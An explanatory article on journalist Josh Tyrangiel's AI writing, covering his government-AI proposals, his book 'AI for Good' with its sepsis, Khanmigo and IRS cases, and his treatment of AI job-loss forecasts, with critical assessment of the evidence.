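# Josh Tyrangiel's position between AI hype and AI doom

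## Tyrangiel's AI columns at The Washington Post

Josh Tyrangiel is an American journalist, editor and television producer who has written about artificial intelligence since 2023, first as a columnist at The Washington Post and later as a staff writer at The Atlantic. His book *AI for Good* came out in May 2026. He has a master's degree in American Studies from Yale and spent his career in magazines and television news, not technology, before he took up AI.

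After more than a decade at *Time*, Tyrangiel became editor of the magazine Bloomberg Businessweek in November 2009 (the date is from Advertising Week's conference biography, *Josh Tyrangiel*). He was also Bloomberg's chief content officer by the time he left on 2 October 2015, according to Poynter's *Ellen Pollock to lead Bloomberg Businessweek, Josh Tyrangiel leaving* (2015). Less than two weeks later, Roush (2015) reported in *Bloomberg’s Tyrangiel joins Vice* that he was going to Vice Media to head a daily news show for HBO. The show, Vice News Tonight, started in 2016 and ran until HBO dropped it in 2019, as the Los Angeles Times' *HBO axes another Vice program, ‘Vice News Tonight’* (2019) reported that June. Tyrangiel left Vice as well, according to TheWrap's *HBO Cancels ‘Vice News Tonight’*. He also produced documentaries. The Post hired him in 2023. Lyceum Agency, which books his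 talks, calls him the paper's "first-ever AI columnist" on its page *Josh Tyrangiel*. By the spring of 2026 he had moved to The Atlantic. He introduced himself as a staff writer there in his newsletter, *Human, In the Loop*, while the book was still forthcoming.

### Accelerationists and doomers

OpenAI, a San Francisco company that builds some of the most capable AI models, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Barrett (2026) recalls in *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Tyrangiel's book, that other kinds of AI had already spent years filtering social-media feeds and helping to decide who got a mortgage or a tax audit. ChatGPT was generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, and anybody could try it. Its success brought two older expectations about AI into the newspapers.

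Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible because they expect very large benefits. Doomers think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. They worry about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Catastrophic risk covers very large harms that fall short of that, such as the failure of a power grid.

Both the hype and the doom predate ChatGPT. The journalist Andy Mills told Info-Tech Research Group that he first noticed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very gloomy writer on AI risk, in podcast interviews around 2013, and that Yudkowsky sounded almost like a biblical prophet. Such warnings had a far larger audience by March 2023, when an open letter asked for an immediate pause on training any system more powerful than the then-current version of ChatGPT. The Free Press, introducing an interview with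 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counted thousands of signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and asked whether AI was the end of the world or the dawn of a new one. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the opposite side. The Japan Times' *Profit, not progress, animates the tech world* (2023) summarized his "techno-optimism" as trusting innovators and scorning those who would restrain them.

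So when OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he came back within days, the press had a story ready. Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, had the division in her headline. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* credited ChatGPT in a single sentence with both the AI boom and the fear of extinction. (The board's own complaint was narrower: Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.)

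Tyrangiel's selling point as a columnist was that he belonged to neither the hype camp nor the doom camp. The podcast host Pablo Torre, an old acquaintance, introduced him in April 2024 as the man to ask instead of "a tech CEO or a doomer prophet", and said that his columns had covered everything from the Defense Department to sports. Barrett, who worked under him at Businessweek for five years, takes the same message from the book, that doomers and cheerleaders deserve equally little deference. Tyrangiel explained what he wanted instead in an essay published in March 2024.

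### "Let AI remake the whole U.S. government"

The essay proposed rebuilding federal services around AI. Tyrangiel explained the proposal to the biographer Walter Isaacson on 12 March in PBS's *Josh Tyrangiel* (2024). He opened with the argument's starting point, Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that financed and delivered the first Covid vaccines.

General Gus Perna, whom the government had put in charge of the operation, arrived in Washington with three colonels, no plan and no money. Besides getting a vaccine made, he had to know what the drug companies, truckers, state agencies and hospitals were each doing, which meant tracking thousands of data streams in formats that did not match. Tyrangiel gives the example of plastic, which has to be tracked because vaccine goes into vials and a shortage can stall everything downstream. Perna used software that cleaned these streams and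 merged them into one application from which officers could make decisions. Barrett, describing the book's account of the episode, calls the software a data dashboard and identifies the supplier as the data company Palantir.

Tyrangiel told Isaacson that this was "the entire reason" the country could produce vaccines and get them to all fifty states at the same time. That overstates it, because a dashboard can show a general that vials are running short, but somebody still has to make them. Washington had also paid manufacturers to start production before the trials were over. Still, with that many suppliers, nobody could have run the operation without a shared and current picture of it. Tyrangiel drew on this example to ask whether the same could be done to "entire government functions" elsewhere.

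Isaacson pointed out that the technology had changed since 2020 and that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, could now answer questions in ordinary words. Tyrangiel agreed and proposed using them at the IRS. He argued that tax law is a body of written rules, that taxpayers usually want to know whether a particular rule applies, and that a model could answer them at any hour and in any language. He granted that such models "hallucinate", or make things up, but thought the danger was small where the data is already structured.

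The switch matters more than either man acknowledged. Perna's software merged records for a small staff who could call the supplier to check a strange number. A tax assistant would hold millions of conversations with people who came to it because they did not know the answer. Warp Speed is decent evidence that the government can combine its data quickly, but it is hardly evidence about whether a chatbot gives correct tax advice.

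Food benefits gave him a stronger case, because there he had a number for how badly the present system works. Isaacson was stunned to read in the essay that officials get 44 percent of decisions wrong in SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. Tyrangiel said that some people go hungry as a result and others collect money they have no right to. He complained that Americans are "defending a status quo that is not worth defending", and argued that AI needs to do better than the clerks but doesn't need to be perfect. That standard is sensible, but applying it requires an error rate for the AI as well as for the clerks, and he had only the clerks'. He himself asked whether an AI system could do better than 44 percent, and answered "For sure" without citing a trial.

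He also wavered on whether a person or AI would make decisions. On food benefits he wanted a human in the loop, with AI supplying the information and a person making the decision. A few minutes later Isaacson asked whether people would accept a machine that made such judgements itself, and Tyrangiel said they would, though it was "a couple of years away from that happening everywhere". He predicted that within three years, by March 2027, AI would be doing the taxes of anyone who used one of the big commercial tax services. If so, he reasoned, the government might as well run one system for everybody and spare each household the cost of a private one.

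Tyrangiel's boldest proposal aimed to reduce suicide among veterans, about 18 of whom kill themselves each day. He cited ProPublica reporting, based on reports by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, which found that staff frequently misdiagnosed or ignored signs of mental distress. He blamed the system more than the people in it. Much of the work was still manual, much of the digital part did not function, and staff lost track of who had which condition. He wanted to give each veteran, and the person treating them, a complete view of the veteran's care, and to add an automated check-in. It would ask how the veteran was feeling and pass the conversation to a human for counselling as soon as it detected distress. He suggested that President Biden make this the national goal and halve the number of suicides in one year.

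Tyrangiel said that good software starts with one small use and learns from it. That approach fits poorly with the essay's twelve-month deadline for preventing more than 3,000 deaths. On the danger, the National Pulse's *WaPo*, a hostile write-up on a partisan right-wing site, quotes him asking whether the risk was worse than 18 suicides a day and answering, "I don't think so." That comparison favors the software because it weighs the tool's possible harm against all 18 deaths rather than the number the tool would prevent, which nobody knew in 2024.

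### Why Washington had not already done it

Tyrangiel argued that the government had not made these gains because it cannot buy software well. Programmers like to say that software is never done, and a civil servant who must defend every purchase before Congress can hardly ask for money for something that will never be finished. He credited the rest of the explanation to Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. Procurement rules grow absurd because officials add to them and never take any away. The government then judges its staff by how faithfully they follow the rules, so they either buy bad software or take a chance and answer for it at a hearing. Each round drives more capable people out, which makes the next one worse. That January, Pahlka had testified to the Senate in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024) that if AI improved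 public services, the main reason would not be how much or how little the government constrained its use.

He also blamed both parties. Democrats did not want to discuss a technology that might shrink the federal workforce, and many Republicans, in his view, wanted to prove that government does not work rather than repair it.

Tyrangiel viewed Biden more favorably than either party, but with reservations. He called the president's executive order on AI smart and comprehensive, and liked that it gave much of the important work to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who understood the subject and had the trust of business. He also thought Biden was right to warn about AI's threat to privacy and elections. But "the vision remains so small compared with the possibilities", he complained in the essay, in a line that The National Pulse quotes. Tyrangiel thought Biden had listed harms to prevent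 but had not explained what AI could do for the government itself, and he told Isaacson that no one else in politics had either.

Tyrangiel still favored regulation. In the same interview, he said that the United States had no AI regulation at all and asked, "what are we waiting for?" He wanted basic rules on privacy and faked images before the end of 2024. Congress passed no general privacy law that year. Isaacson wondered whether the lack of rules was why America led the world in AI. Tyrangiel was not sure that it did lead, and pointed to China's AI and a competitive model from Abu Dhabi, both developed under heavy state direction.

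### Catastrophic risk in the Post columns

Tyrangiel touched on catastrophe when he told Isaacson that some people had proposed tracking AI chips much as governments track uranium. The reasoning was that anyone who wants to do "something nasty" with AI needs enormous computing power, which takes expensive chips, and inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects. Tyrangiel called the idea super ambitious. He didn't estimate the danger, and neither man mentioned extinction.

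Lyceum Agency lists five of Tyrangiel's Post pieces, without dates: the government essay, one on students dropping out of college, one on a model that predicts when people die, "Someday Soon, We'll Miss AI's Hallucinations" and "A Mothra vs. Godzilla Battle Looms Over AI". None of the titles mentions extinction or any other catastrophe. But a lecture bureau picks articles that will sell lectures, and a headline can leave out most of an argument, so the list doesn't show how much of his Post work dealt with catastrophic risk. It also doesn't show whether he thought extinction unlikely or simply outside his beat.

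In March 2024, Tyrangiel took a calm view of AI's effect on jobs. Most economists he spoke to expected no dramatic change for three to five years. Official projections showed job prospects for translators and transcribers worsening only after that, and earlier technologies, such as tractors, had eventually created new kinds of work. He added that nobody knew whether this time would be the same, and that talk of abolishing drudgery sounds different to people who earn their living from it.

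### After the essay

Within a year of the essay, a different administration was pushing AI into the federal government. Musk, who had signed the letter asking for a pause, was the public face of the effort as the unofficial leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) argued that his vision of an AI-powered government was more about consolidating power than helping the public, though another administration could put the same tools to better use. The obstacles Tyrangiel described in 2024 included timid officials and self-interested parties, but not a government eager for AI whose aims he did not share.

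Measured by adoption alone, the federal government has moved far in the direction Tyrangiel wanted. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the White House budget office told every agency in April 2025 to speed up its use of AI. A year later, the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilot. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning that they can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for a citizen, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those. But the inventory doesn't show whether fewer veterans are dying or fewer families are losing food benefits by mistake.

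In May 2026, on The Bulwark's *Tech Broke Democracy With Social Media. AI Is Next*, Tyrangiel still cited Warp Speed and the tax service as examples of AI improving government. By then he was also explaining why such successes are so rare.

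## How he tests promises about AI

Tyrangiel puts part of the blame on hype, which he calls "the enemy" in *Everything You've Heard About AI Is Missing the Point*, his summary of *AI for Good*. He argues that hype draws investment away from dull problems and toward flashy demonstrations, then provokes a backlash when the promised miracle doesn't come. His answer is to listen less to the people selling AI and go to see what somebody has managed to do with it.

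He described how he arrived at this method in *The Secret to Understanding AI* (2026), an essay The Atlantic published on 7 May, five days before the book came out. After ChatGPT appeared, he spent months talking to accelerationists and doomers, and he noticed what each stood to gain. The accelerationists often ran AI companies, took money from them, or hoped to. He named Elon Musk as the doomers' leader. Musk had sued OpenAI in the name of its founding mission, but Tyrangiel thought it more plausible that he wanted to slow Sam Altman down until his own start-up, xAI, could catch up.

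A speaker's motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. Discounting claims because of the speaker's motive also works less well on doomers than on salesmen, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, was predicting disaster a decade before xAI existed.

Exasperated, Tyrangiel then asked Danny Hillis, a computer scientist known for his work on parallel processing, what AI was good for. "Try to imagine the tech without the tech companies," Hillis said. He was certain that an "AI counterculture" existed outside the industry and suggested that Tyrangiel write about it. So Tyrangiel looked for people with problems that ordinary methods had not solved, watched them apply AI, and reported what changed. He found doctors in Cleveland, teachers in Indiana, officials at the tax service, and Kristy Johnson, a scientist who is trying to build a tool to interpret the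 sounds her nonverbal son makes.

He offers no general theory of good AI. In *AI's Better Angels*, a sympathetic review, Arnold observes that the book tells stories instead of making an argument, and that its characters care about AI only because it might help with something they already loved. Tyrangiel comes closest to a rule in a talk he gave in June, which Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways From "AI for Good"* (2026) recounts. He said that AI should add to human judgement and not replace it, that people must be able to oversee its output, and that those who do the work, more than technical experts, should decide where it goes.

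Choosing cases this way tends to miss people who tried AI and gave it up. A nurse who used an AI tool for a month and went back to her clipboard is hard to find and gives a writer little material for a chapter. The book can therefore show that a use is possible and how much trouble it takes, but it gives little evidence of how often such projects work. Tyrangiel partly makes up for this by including the disappointments.

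### Large promises and profit forecasts

Tyrangiel mostly jokes about large forecasts of AI's economic value. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2023 that generative AI could be worth $4.4 trillion a year in corporate profits, and Morgan Stanley estimated $40 trillion in operational efficiencies. Tyrangiel calls such projections "CFO fan fiction, written in Excel". He doesn't examine their assumptions, but asks what AI will do for people "with mortgages and sick parents". That is a separate question, because a profit forecast could come true without helping any of them.

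He is also skeptical of the labs' promises. He told Walter Isaacson in PBS's *AI for Good?* (2026) that the claim that AI will cure cancer or mitigate climate change is "great, but hard to believe". Isaacson was disappointed that the book's hospital examples were so modest, and Tyrangiel replied that "little evolutionary steps" would lead to the revolutionary ones, which were "not that far away". This is also a promise, and Tyrangiel gave no date for it or way to test it.

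Kirkus Reviews, as quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page *AI for Good*, praised the book as a "sharply observed critique of AI hype". Chafkin (2026), in *AI For Good*, a review for The New York Times, came close to the opposite view. He expected chief innovation officers and management consultants to recommend the book enthusiastically, at a time when trillions of dollars in paper wealth depend on convincing more people to use chatbots. Both have a point, because Tyrangiel makes fun of the sales pitch, but a sober story about a hospital promotes AI more effectively than any claim about curing cancer.

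### Sepsis at the Cleveland Clinic

The hospital story he tells most often is about sepsis, an out-of-control reaction to infection that he says kills about 350,000 Americans a year. Early on it can look like a cold or dehydration, and by the time it is obvious the patient may be dying. The Cleveland Clinic uses software from a company called Bayesian Health that reads each patient's lab results, vital signs and clinical notes as they come in. The software sorts patients into three levels of risk and beeps. "That's all it does," Tyrangiel told Isaacson. A doctor decides what to do next.

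He reported that the clinic reduced its sepsis deaths by 41 percent "over the course of a year", which he said meant a thousand lives saved "in part" by doctors and AI working together. Barrett gives a slightly different version from the book, in which mortality fell by 40 percent between 2021 and 2024.

Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons. If the deaths run into the thousands, a drop of two-fifths is unlikely to be chance, so the comparison is good evidence that something improved. But it doesn't show how many patients would have died without the software, which was not the only change. The clinic was also training its staff to suspect sepsis, and its main campus had a dedicated sepsis emergency team. In a news release, Cleveland Clinic (2025) credited a variety of these initiatives for improved survival over the past several years. And 2021 was a pandemic year, so the starting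 point may have been unusually bad.

Tyrangiel reports that the clinic's leaders themselves raised another possibility. Doctors and nurses may have watched more closely because they knew the hospital was comparing their work with the AI's. In that case the software did help, but almost any monitoring might have done the same, and the effect could fade as people get used to it.

A decline that starts in 2021 must also include improvements from before the software arrived. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the system arrived at the clinic in 2023, and the pilot at the clinic's Fairview hospital, which covered more than 3,330 patients, ran in 2024 and the first part of 2025.

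It also matters whether the 40 percent refers to the number of deaths or to the share of sepsis patients who die. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 1,000 cases and 200 of the patients die, a rate of 20 percent. If software then finds 460 previously missed mild cases, and all of those patients would have recovered anyway, the rate drops to under 14 percent. That is almost a third lower, even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. An increase in diagnoses of this size is plausible, because the Fairview pilot identified 46 percent more cases than the older alert tools did.

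A second estimate comes from Bayesian Health's earlier research at five other hospitals, where the clinic's release cites an 18 percent relative reduction in mortality. 24x7 gives the same figure for dozens of American hospitals. If 41 percent corresponds to a thousand lives, the clinic had been losing roughly 2,400 patients to sepsis, and 18 percent of those would be about 440. This is a rough calculation, and it generously credits the software with the whole 18 percent. Saving 440 lives would be an excellent result, but it is less than half the number a listener would take from the interview.

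The other complaint is about false alarms. Barrett writes that the detector still sounds too many, which takes up nurses' and physicians' time. The clinic counted a tenth as many false alerts as with its old tools. Both can be true if the old tools were terrible. In the company's published research, physicians confirmed only about one in three of the cases the system flagged. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas program, found the book well-intentioned but unconvincing. Its reviewer notes that the software had not reached its target of 90 percent accuracy by publication, and grants only that AI had contributed "at least in a small way".

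That seems too grudging, given the earlier warnings and the results elsewhere. Tyrangiel's "in part" is about right, but he drops it in his summary of the book, where the heading is that AI "is already saving lives". The clinic introduced the software in some hospitals before others, so it could have run a better test by comparing death rates in hospitals that had the software with rates in those still waiting for it.

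Tyrangiel discounts claims according to the speaker's motives, and he ought to do so here too. Arnold quotes the clinic's chief executive, Tomislav Mihaljevic, saying he has no interest in leading an AI company. But the clinic has invested in Bayesian Health and discloses in its own release that it may profit from sales of the system.

### Khanmigo

The tutoring chatbot Khanmigo began with the kind of promise Tyrangiel distrusts. In 2023 Sal Khan, whose nonprofit Khan Academy offers free online lessons and exercises, predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", with a personal tutor for every student on the planet.

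Barrett's account of the book shows how hard it was to build even one AI tutor. OpenAI's model was inconsistent at elementary math and made up facts and sources for them. Fine-tuning fixed some of this but caused new errors. Fifty-three school districts with 65,000 students tried the tutor, and the eighth graders Tyrangiel met were "wildly unimpressed". An Indiana superintendent told him that many of her students "don't know how to ask questions", which is a serious handicap with a tutor that depends on students' questions.

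He found more to admire among teachers. A chemistry teacher in Indiana gave Khanmigo her lesson plan and a list of the materials in her classroom, then worked with it to turn a lecture into a lab. Tyrangiel sat in and saw a joyful class of tenth and eleventh graders. One good lesson with a visiting journalist in the room is weak evidence. Kristen Musall tried Khanmigo with her geometry students and gave it up. She teaches at Hobart High, also an early adopter in Indiana and possibly the same school.

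In April 2026, weeks before the book came out, Khan took back much of his prediction. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told the education site Chalkbeat, in an interview that WSB-TV ran as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan later denied having said that AI tutoring had failed. His complaint was about the first version of Khanmigo. The redesigned version prompts students to explain how they got an answer instead of waiting for them to ask.

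In August, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) reported a two-year controlled trial in *One Click Away*. It took place in 18 Tennessee middle schools, among students who were already getting extra help in math. In each school, they randomly picked one or two of the three grades to practice on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the others carried on as usual. Both groups were in the same schools at the same time, so ordinary changes over time can't explain a gap between them, as they could with the sepsis figures.

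The students with Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Good one-on-one human tutoring achieves a third of a standard deviation or more. Earlier research would predict about the same gains from Khan Academy without any AI. Nearly everyone tried the chatbot, Khanmigo, at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Khan emphasized the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But that figure measures the effect of the whole program, and the trial can't isolate what the chatbot added because it had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

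Tyrangiel talked to students and found the main problem, that most of them don't ask, before the trial measured it. His case for the software's success is weaker. Noting that more districts were signing up, he wrote that "the marketplace has rendered its own verdict". But administrators buy the software, so sign-ups don't show whether children learn from it, and Musall said that the administrators at her school were keener than the teachers.

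### The tax service

Tyrangiel proposed a tax assistant in 2024, then visited the Internal Revenue Service a week before that year's presidential election and reported on what officials were doing with AI. The commissioner, Danny Werfel, began with the obstacles. The IRS may not hand "inherently governmental" work to software, it has to serve people who file in pencil, and many AI products fail its privacy rules. Then he quietly listed what his staff were doing with AI anyway. It was directing callers to the right person and helping employees spot complex tax evasion. Kaschit Pandya, then the chief technology officer, had used it to reorganize the manuals that telephone staff search while callers wait.

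The biggest job was to rewrite the database that holds every individual taxpayer's record. It runs on programming languages so old that the people who know them are retiring and dying faster than the agency can replace them. Starting in 2014, the IRS had experts in the old code sit with modern programmers and rebuild it piece by piece. By November 2024 they had done 90 percent. For the equally large business file, Pandya wanted AI models to extract the logic of the old code and give the developers a draft, which they would still have to turn into a working system. Tyrangiel writes that AI does in days what used to take months, but he gives no independent measurement of that.

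Werfel resigned on Inauguration Day in January 2025. The IRS had four acting commissioners in three months, and thousands of employees took buyouts. In March the agency told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that it had paused its modernization while it reconsidered its priorities. The GAO report describes a draft plan to replace 23 programs with nine initiatives. Many of the old projects were still on hold or canceled that June. Some later resumed, including call center modernization, according to FedScoop.

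Tyrangiel nevertheless concludes that Pandya and his colleagues "proved" that careful adoption can improve a bureaucracy. They had made a start, and the national taxpayer advocate told Congress in 2024 that despair had "turned to cautious optimism", although she was judging the IRS as a whole and not its AI. Ethics Unwrapped objects that Werfel left before he could carry out much of his plan. The only government success its reviewer found in the book was a small one in East Lansing, Michigan, where cameras on recycling trucks spot the wrong kind of rubbish and the city sends the household a postcard.

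Tyrangiel concluded on PBS that "you still actually have to want to have a government" for AI to improve one. That's a fair reading of 2025, but it also makes his case hard to disprove, because he can credit AI when a project works and blame whoever was in charge when it stops.

### Can the technology be separated from the companies?

Khanmigo is a poor fit for Hillis's advice. OpenAI's leaders approached Khan in the summer of 2022, months before they released ChatGPT, and gave him early access to a stronger model. Barrett writes that they hoped to benefit from some of his credibility. One of the book's main examples of AI outside the industry therefore started as an industry showcase. In September 2026, LA School Report still described Khanmigo as relying on OpenAI's technology.

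Khan Academy does control a good deal. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit's own account of its engineering, describes a system in which developers can swap models by editing a line or two of settings, then test the change on live conversations. In one experiment, they cut back the guidance that a math-checking component gave the tutor. The tutor gave away final answers 85.5 percent less often, but students' cognitive engagement fell by 18 percent, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer. Khan Academy decides what counts as good tutoring, and OpenAI supplies the model. If OpenAI raised its prices, Khan Academy could look for another supplier, but the paper names only OpenAI models.

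Reviewers objected more to Palantir. The book opens with what Tyrangiel calls his AI awakening, which came from a YouTube video about the dashboard Palantir built for General Perna's vaccine operation. Chafkin, who has written a biography of the company's co-founder Peter Thiel, found it strange to include Palantir alongside the doctors and teachers, since it also supplies software for the Trump administration's immigration raids. Tyrangiel dismisses that discussion in the book as "kind of trivial". Barrett, who likes the book, calls this a misstep.

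Tyrangiel's defense is that Palantir's work of tidying data is "almost comically dull". At the Cleveland Clinic its software tracks which patients are about to leave, and he credits it with cutting emergency room waits by 90 minutes. Palantir's other customers don't make a patient who gets a bed sooner any worse off, but they deserve serious attention if Tyrangiel means it when he writes that "tools reflect the intentions of whoever’s holding them". He gave a better answer than "trivial" when Isaacson brought up facial recognition cameras in New Orleans, agreeing that people will naturally reject a system nobody has explained to them.

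The vaccine story may not be about AI at all. Simon & Schuster's page for *AI For Good* claims that the end of the pandemic depended on AI's ability to standardize logistical data. But according to Ethics Unwrapped, some of the people who ran the vaccine operation deny that AI played a role.

Hillis's advice is useful for deciding whether a tool works, because whether a sepsis alert catches an infection doesn't depend on how much its maker is worth. It is much less useful for deciding whether to rely on the tool, since the maker sets the price, can change the product and may hold the data.

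### Evolutionary steps and the results of late 2026

At the Aspen event, the economist Melissa Kearney told Tyrangiel that his examples were evolutionary, not revolutionary. He answered that the demand for revolution comes from labs with a product to market. He has been right so far about hospitals and schools, but in mathematics the larger claims have held up much better. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A month later a start-up's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*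 (2026). Part of the difference is that a proof only has to be correct, while a sepsis alert helps only if a nurse has time to respond. Weather forecasting falls between the two, and would fit Tyrangiel's book well except that an AI lab, Google DeepMind, built the model. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the forecasters who use it still make the decisions.

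## How he treats warnings about jobs and loss of control

The people who run AI labs forecast harm as well as miracles. Tyrangiel took up one of their most specific warnings, mass unemployment, in a February 2026 Atlantic cover story, which a website has reposted as Kritik Bakis' *America Isn’t Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs* (2026). He had been calm about jobs two years earlier, but in this story he wrote that AI might do to the workforce what an asteroid did to the dinosaurs.

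Dario Amodei, who runs the AI lab Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He also thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, expected half of all white-collar workers to lose their jobs within a decade. Sam Altman said he and his friends in the industry had a bet on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear.

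A forecast like Amodei's is both a warning to junior staff and a sales pitch to their employers. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told Tyrangiel that technology executives want people to believe the market for automation is preordained. Tyrangiel is usually quick to ask what a speaker stands to gain, but he didn't dismiss these forecasts for that reason. He found it extraordinary that the owners of capital were telling workers the ice was about to crack "while continuing to stomp on it".

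### Why he makes speed the deciding question

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, told Tyrangiel in September 2025 that it was too early to see any effect on jobs. Goolsbee reasoned that if AI had left companies overstaffed, output per worker should be growing slowly, but it had been growing fast. He thought it would take years to learn whether AI was a technology on the scale of electricity. One nearer danger was an investment crash like the one in 2001, when companies found they had laid far too much fiber-optic cable and people lost their jobs "the old-fashioned way".

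The main evidence for an early effect was then only weeks old. The Canaries paper, as economists call it, used millions of monthly payroll records analyzed by three researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to generative AI had fallen by about 13 percent since late 2022, which is far less than half even if AI caused the whole drop. Critics replied that youth employment fluctuates anyway and that interest rates had risen sharply in the same period. Tyrangiel leaves out that the researchers had tried to rule out interest rates by comparing workers within the same firms.

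Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor, a labor economist, don't assume that new jobs will replace the lost ones. They argue that slow change gives a society time to adapt, and Acemoglu expects change to be slow. Before a company can use AI widely, it has to connect the AI to its data, which often sits on old mainframes that nobody fully understands. Old equipment also slowed the adoption of electricity. Factories of the 1880s ran on steam engines in the basement, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, and most owners waited for that equipment to wear out. The large economic gains from electricity took 40 years.

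Tyrangiel uses two examples to show why the speed of job losses matters. If a profession loses 3 percent of its people a year, he writes, hardly anyone notices, though a third of the jobs are gone in a decade. (Compounded, the loss is closer to a quarter.) He contrasts this with the China shock, Autor's best-known subject. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States lost 13 percent of its manufacturing jobs, about 2 million, in six years, and many of the workers never recovered.

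But 13 percent in six years is only about 2.3 percent a year, which is slower than the decline nobody is supposed to notice. Speed can't be all that matters. The China shock did so much damage because it hit a few industries, such as textiles and furniture, concentrated in the South, and because people lost jobs they had expected to keep. Tyrangiel also worries that geography won't confine AI, but that could make the losses easier to bear, since a country absorbs scattered losses better than the same number in a few towns.

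Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, accepts that speed matters but expects AI to spread much faster. He told Tyrangiel that people introduced earlier machines slowly because those machines were dumb, but that smart machines "can roll themselves out". Companies already sell AI tools that install other AI tools, which Tyrangiel says can cut the time by as much as half. Competition adds pressure, because once one consulting firm produces its research with AI and undercuts its rivals, they have to follow. Korinek expected a very noticeable effect on jobs as early as 2026. But halving 40 years still leaves 20, so his forecast requires a much bigger acceleration than the one Tyrangiel cites.

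Tyrangiel also found a reason for fast job cuts that doesn't depend on how good the technology is. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, told him that investors had lost patience and that firing people is the quickest way for a chief executive to produce results. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, called it "a fever". In an April PBS interview by Bennett and Jacobson, Tyrangiel said that the heads of the largest companies had all told him they would make cuts if they had no gains to show. Readers can't check this claim, and in February he had written that the chief executives of Walmart, Amazon, Ford and others declined or ignored his interview requests, so presumably some of them talked off the record.

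### What would confirm the forecasts

Walter Isaacson objected on PBS in May that he had been hearing such predictions for three to five years, while the latest figures showed more people in work. Tyrangiel conceded the point about the figures but replied that the worried economists expected significant change by the end of the year.

That answer includes a date but not the size of the effect. The same is true of Korinek's "very noticeable" effect, so each side could interpret a modest rise in unemployment differently.

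Amodei's forecast is easier to test because it includes numbers. The American labor force is roughly 170 million people, so 10 percent unemployment would mean about 17 million out of work, which would be obvious. His five years run until May 2030, so he could still be right.

### What he asks of government

The second half of the cover story is about Washington, where Tyrangiel found hardly anyone preparing. Gary Peters, a Democratic senator from Michigan, had been trying to revive and extend Trade Adjustment Assistance. Since 1974 this program had given retraining, wage insurance and help with moving to more than 5 million people who lost their jobs to trade. Peters's 2018 bill to include workers displaced by automation failed in Congress, and the program's authorization expired in 2022. Tyrangiel calls this "very stupid", since the country had about 700,000 unfilled factory and construction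 jobs and somebody has to pay to train workers for them.

The program was cheap, at roughly half a billion dollars a year, but it served only about 100,000 people a year, or five million over almost half a century. Unemployment of 10 percent would put roughly 10 million more people out of work.

Tyrangiel also listened to people with much bigger plans. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a shorter working week and a "robot tax" on large corporations. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, wanted the government to own perhaps half of the AI companies "as a starter". Tyrangiel endorses none of these proposals and doubts Congress could pass them. A political fund called Leading the Future had reportedly secured $100 million from a venture-capital firm, an OpenAI co-founder and the co-founder's wife to oppose candidates who hinder the industry.

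His own modest request is for more money for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose household survey is the basis of most research on AI and employment. The survey reaches only 60,000 households and hasn't grown in 20 years. A larger sample and some questions about AI at work would cost a few million dollars. The request follows from his argument, because if speed decides the outcome, somebody has to measure it. But better statistics help mainly if Acemoglu and Autor are right. Tyrangiel explained in April that the economists on Korinek's side think it will be too late to act once the losses show up in the data.

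### The "defensive crouch"

In May, shortly before the book came out, Tyrangiel turned from what governments should do to what his readers should do. In his Atlantic essay, he granted that AI brings misuse, malfunction and a temptation to replace people instead of teaching them new skills, and he understood why some would like it to go away. But he wrote that "defensive crouches" "don't actually stop anything", and that people who adopt one get hit on the back of the head. He urged readers to work with AI themselves and make it serve the things they care about. On PBS that month, he warned that if the public leaves the choices to the companies, the result will be a great deal of automation, with the profits going to the companies. He wanted people to insist on a human in the loop, as with the sepsis alert.

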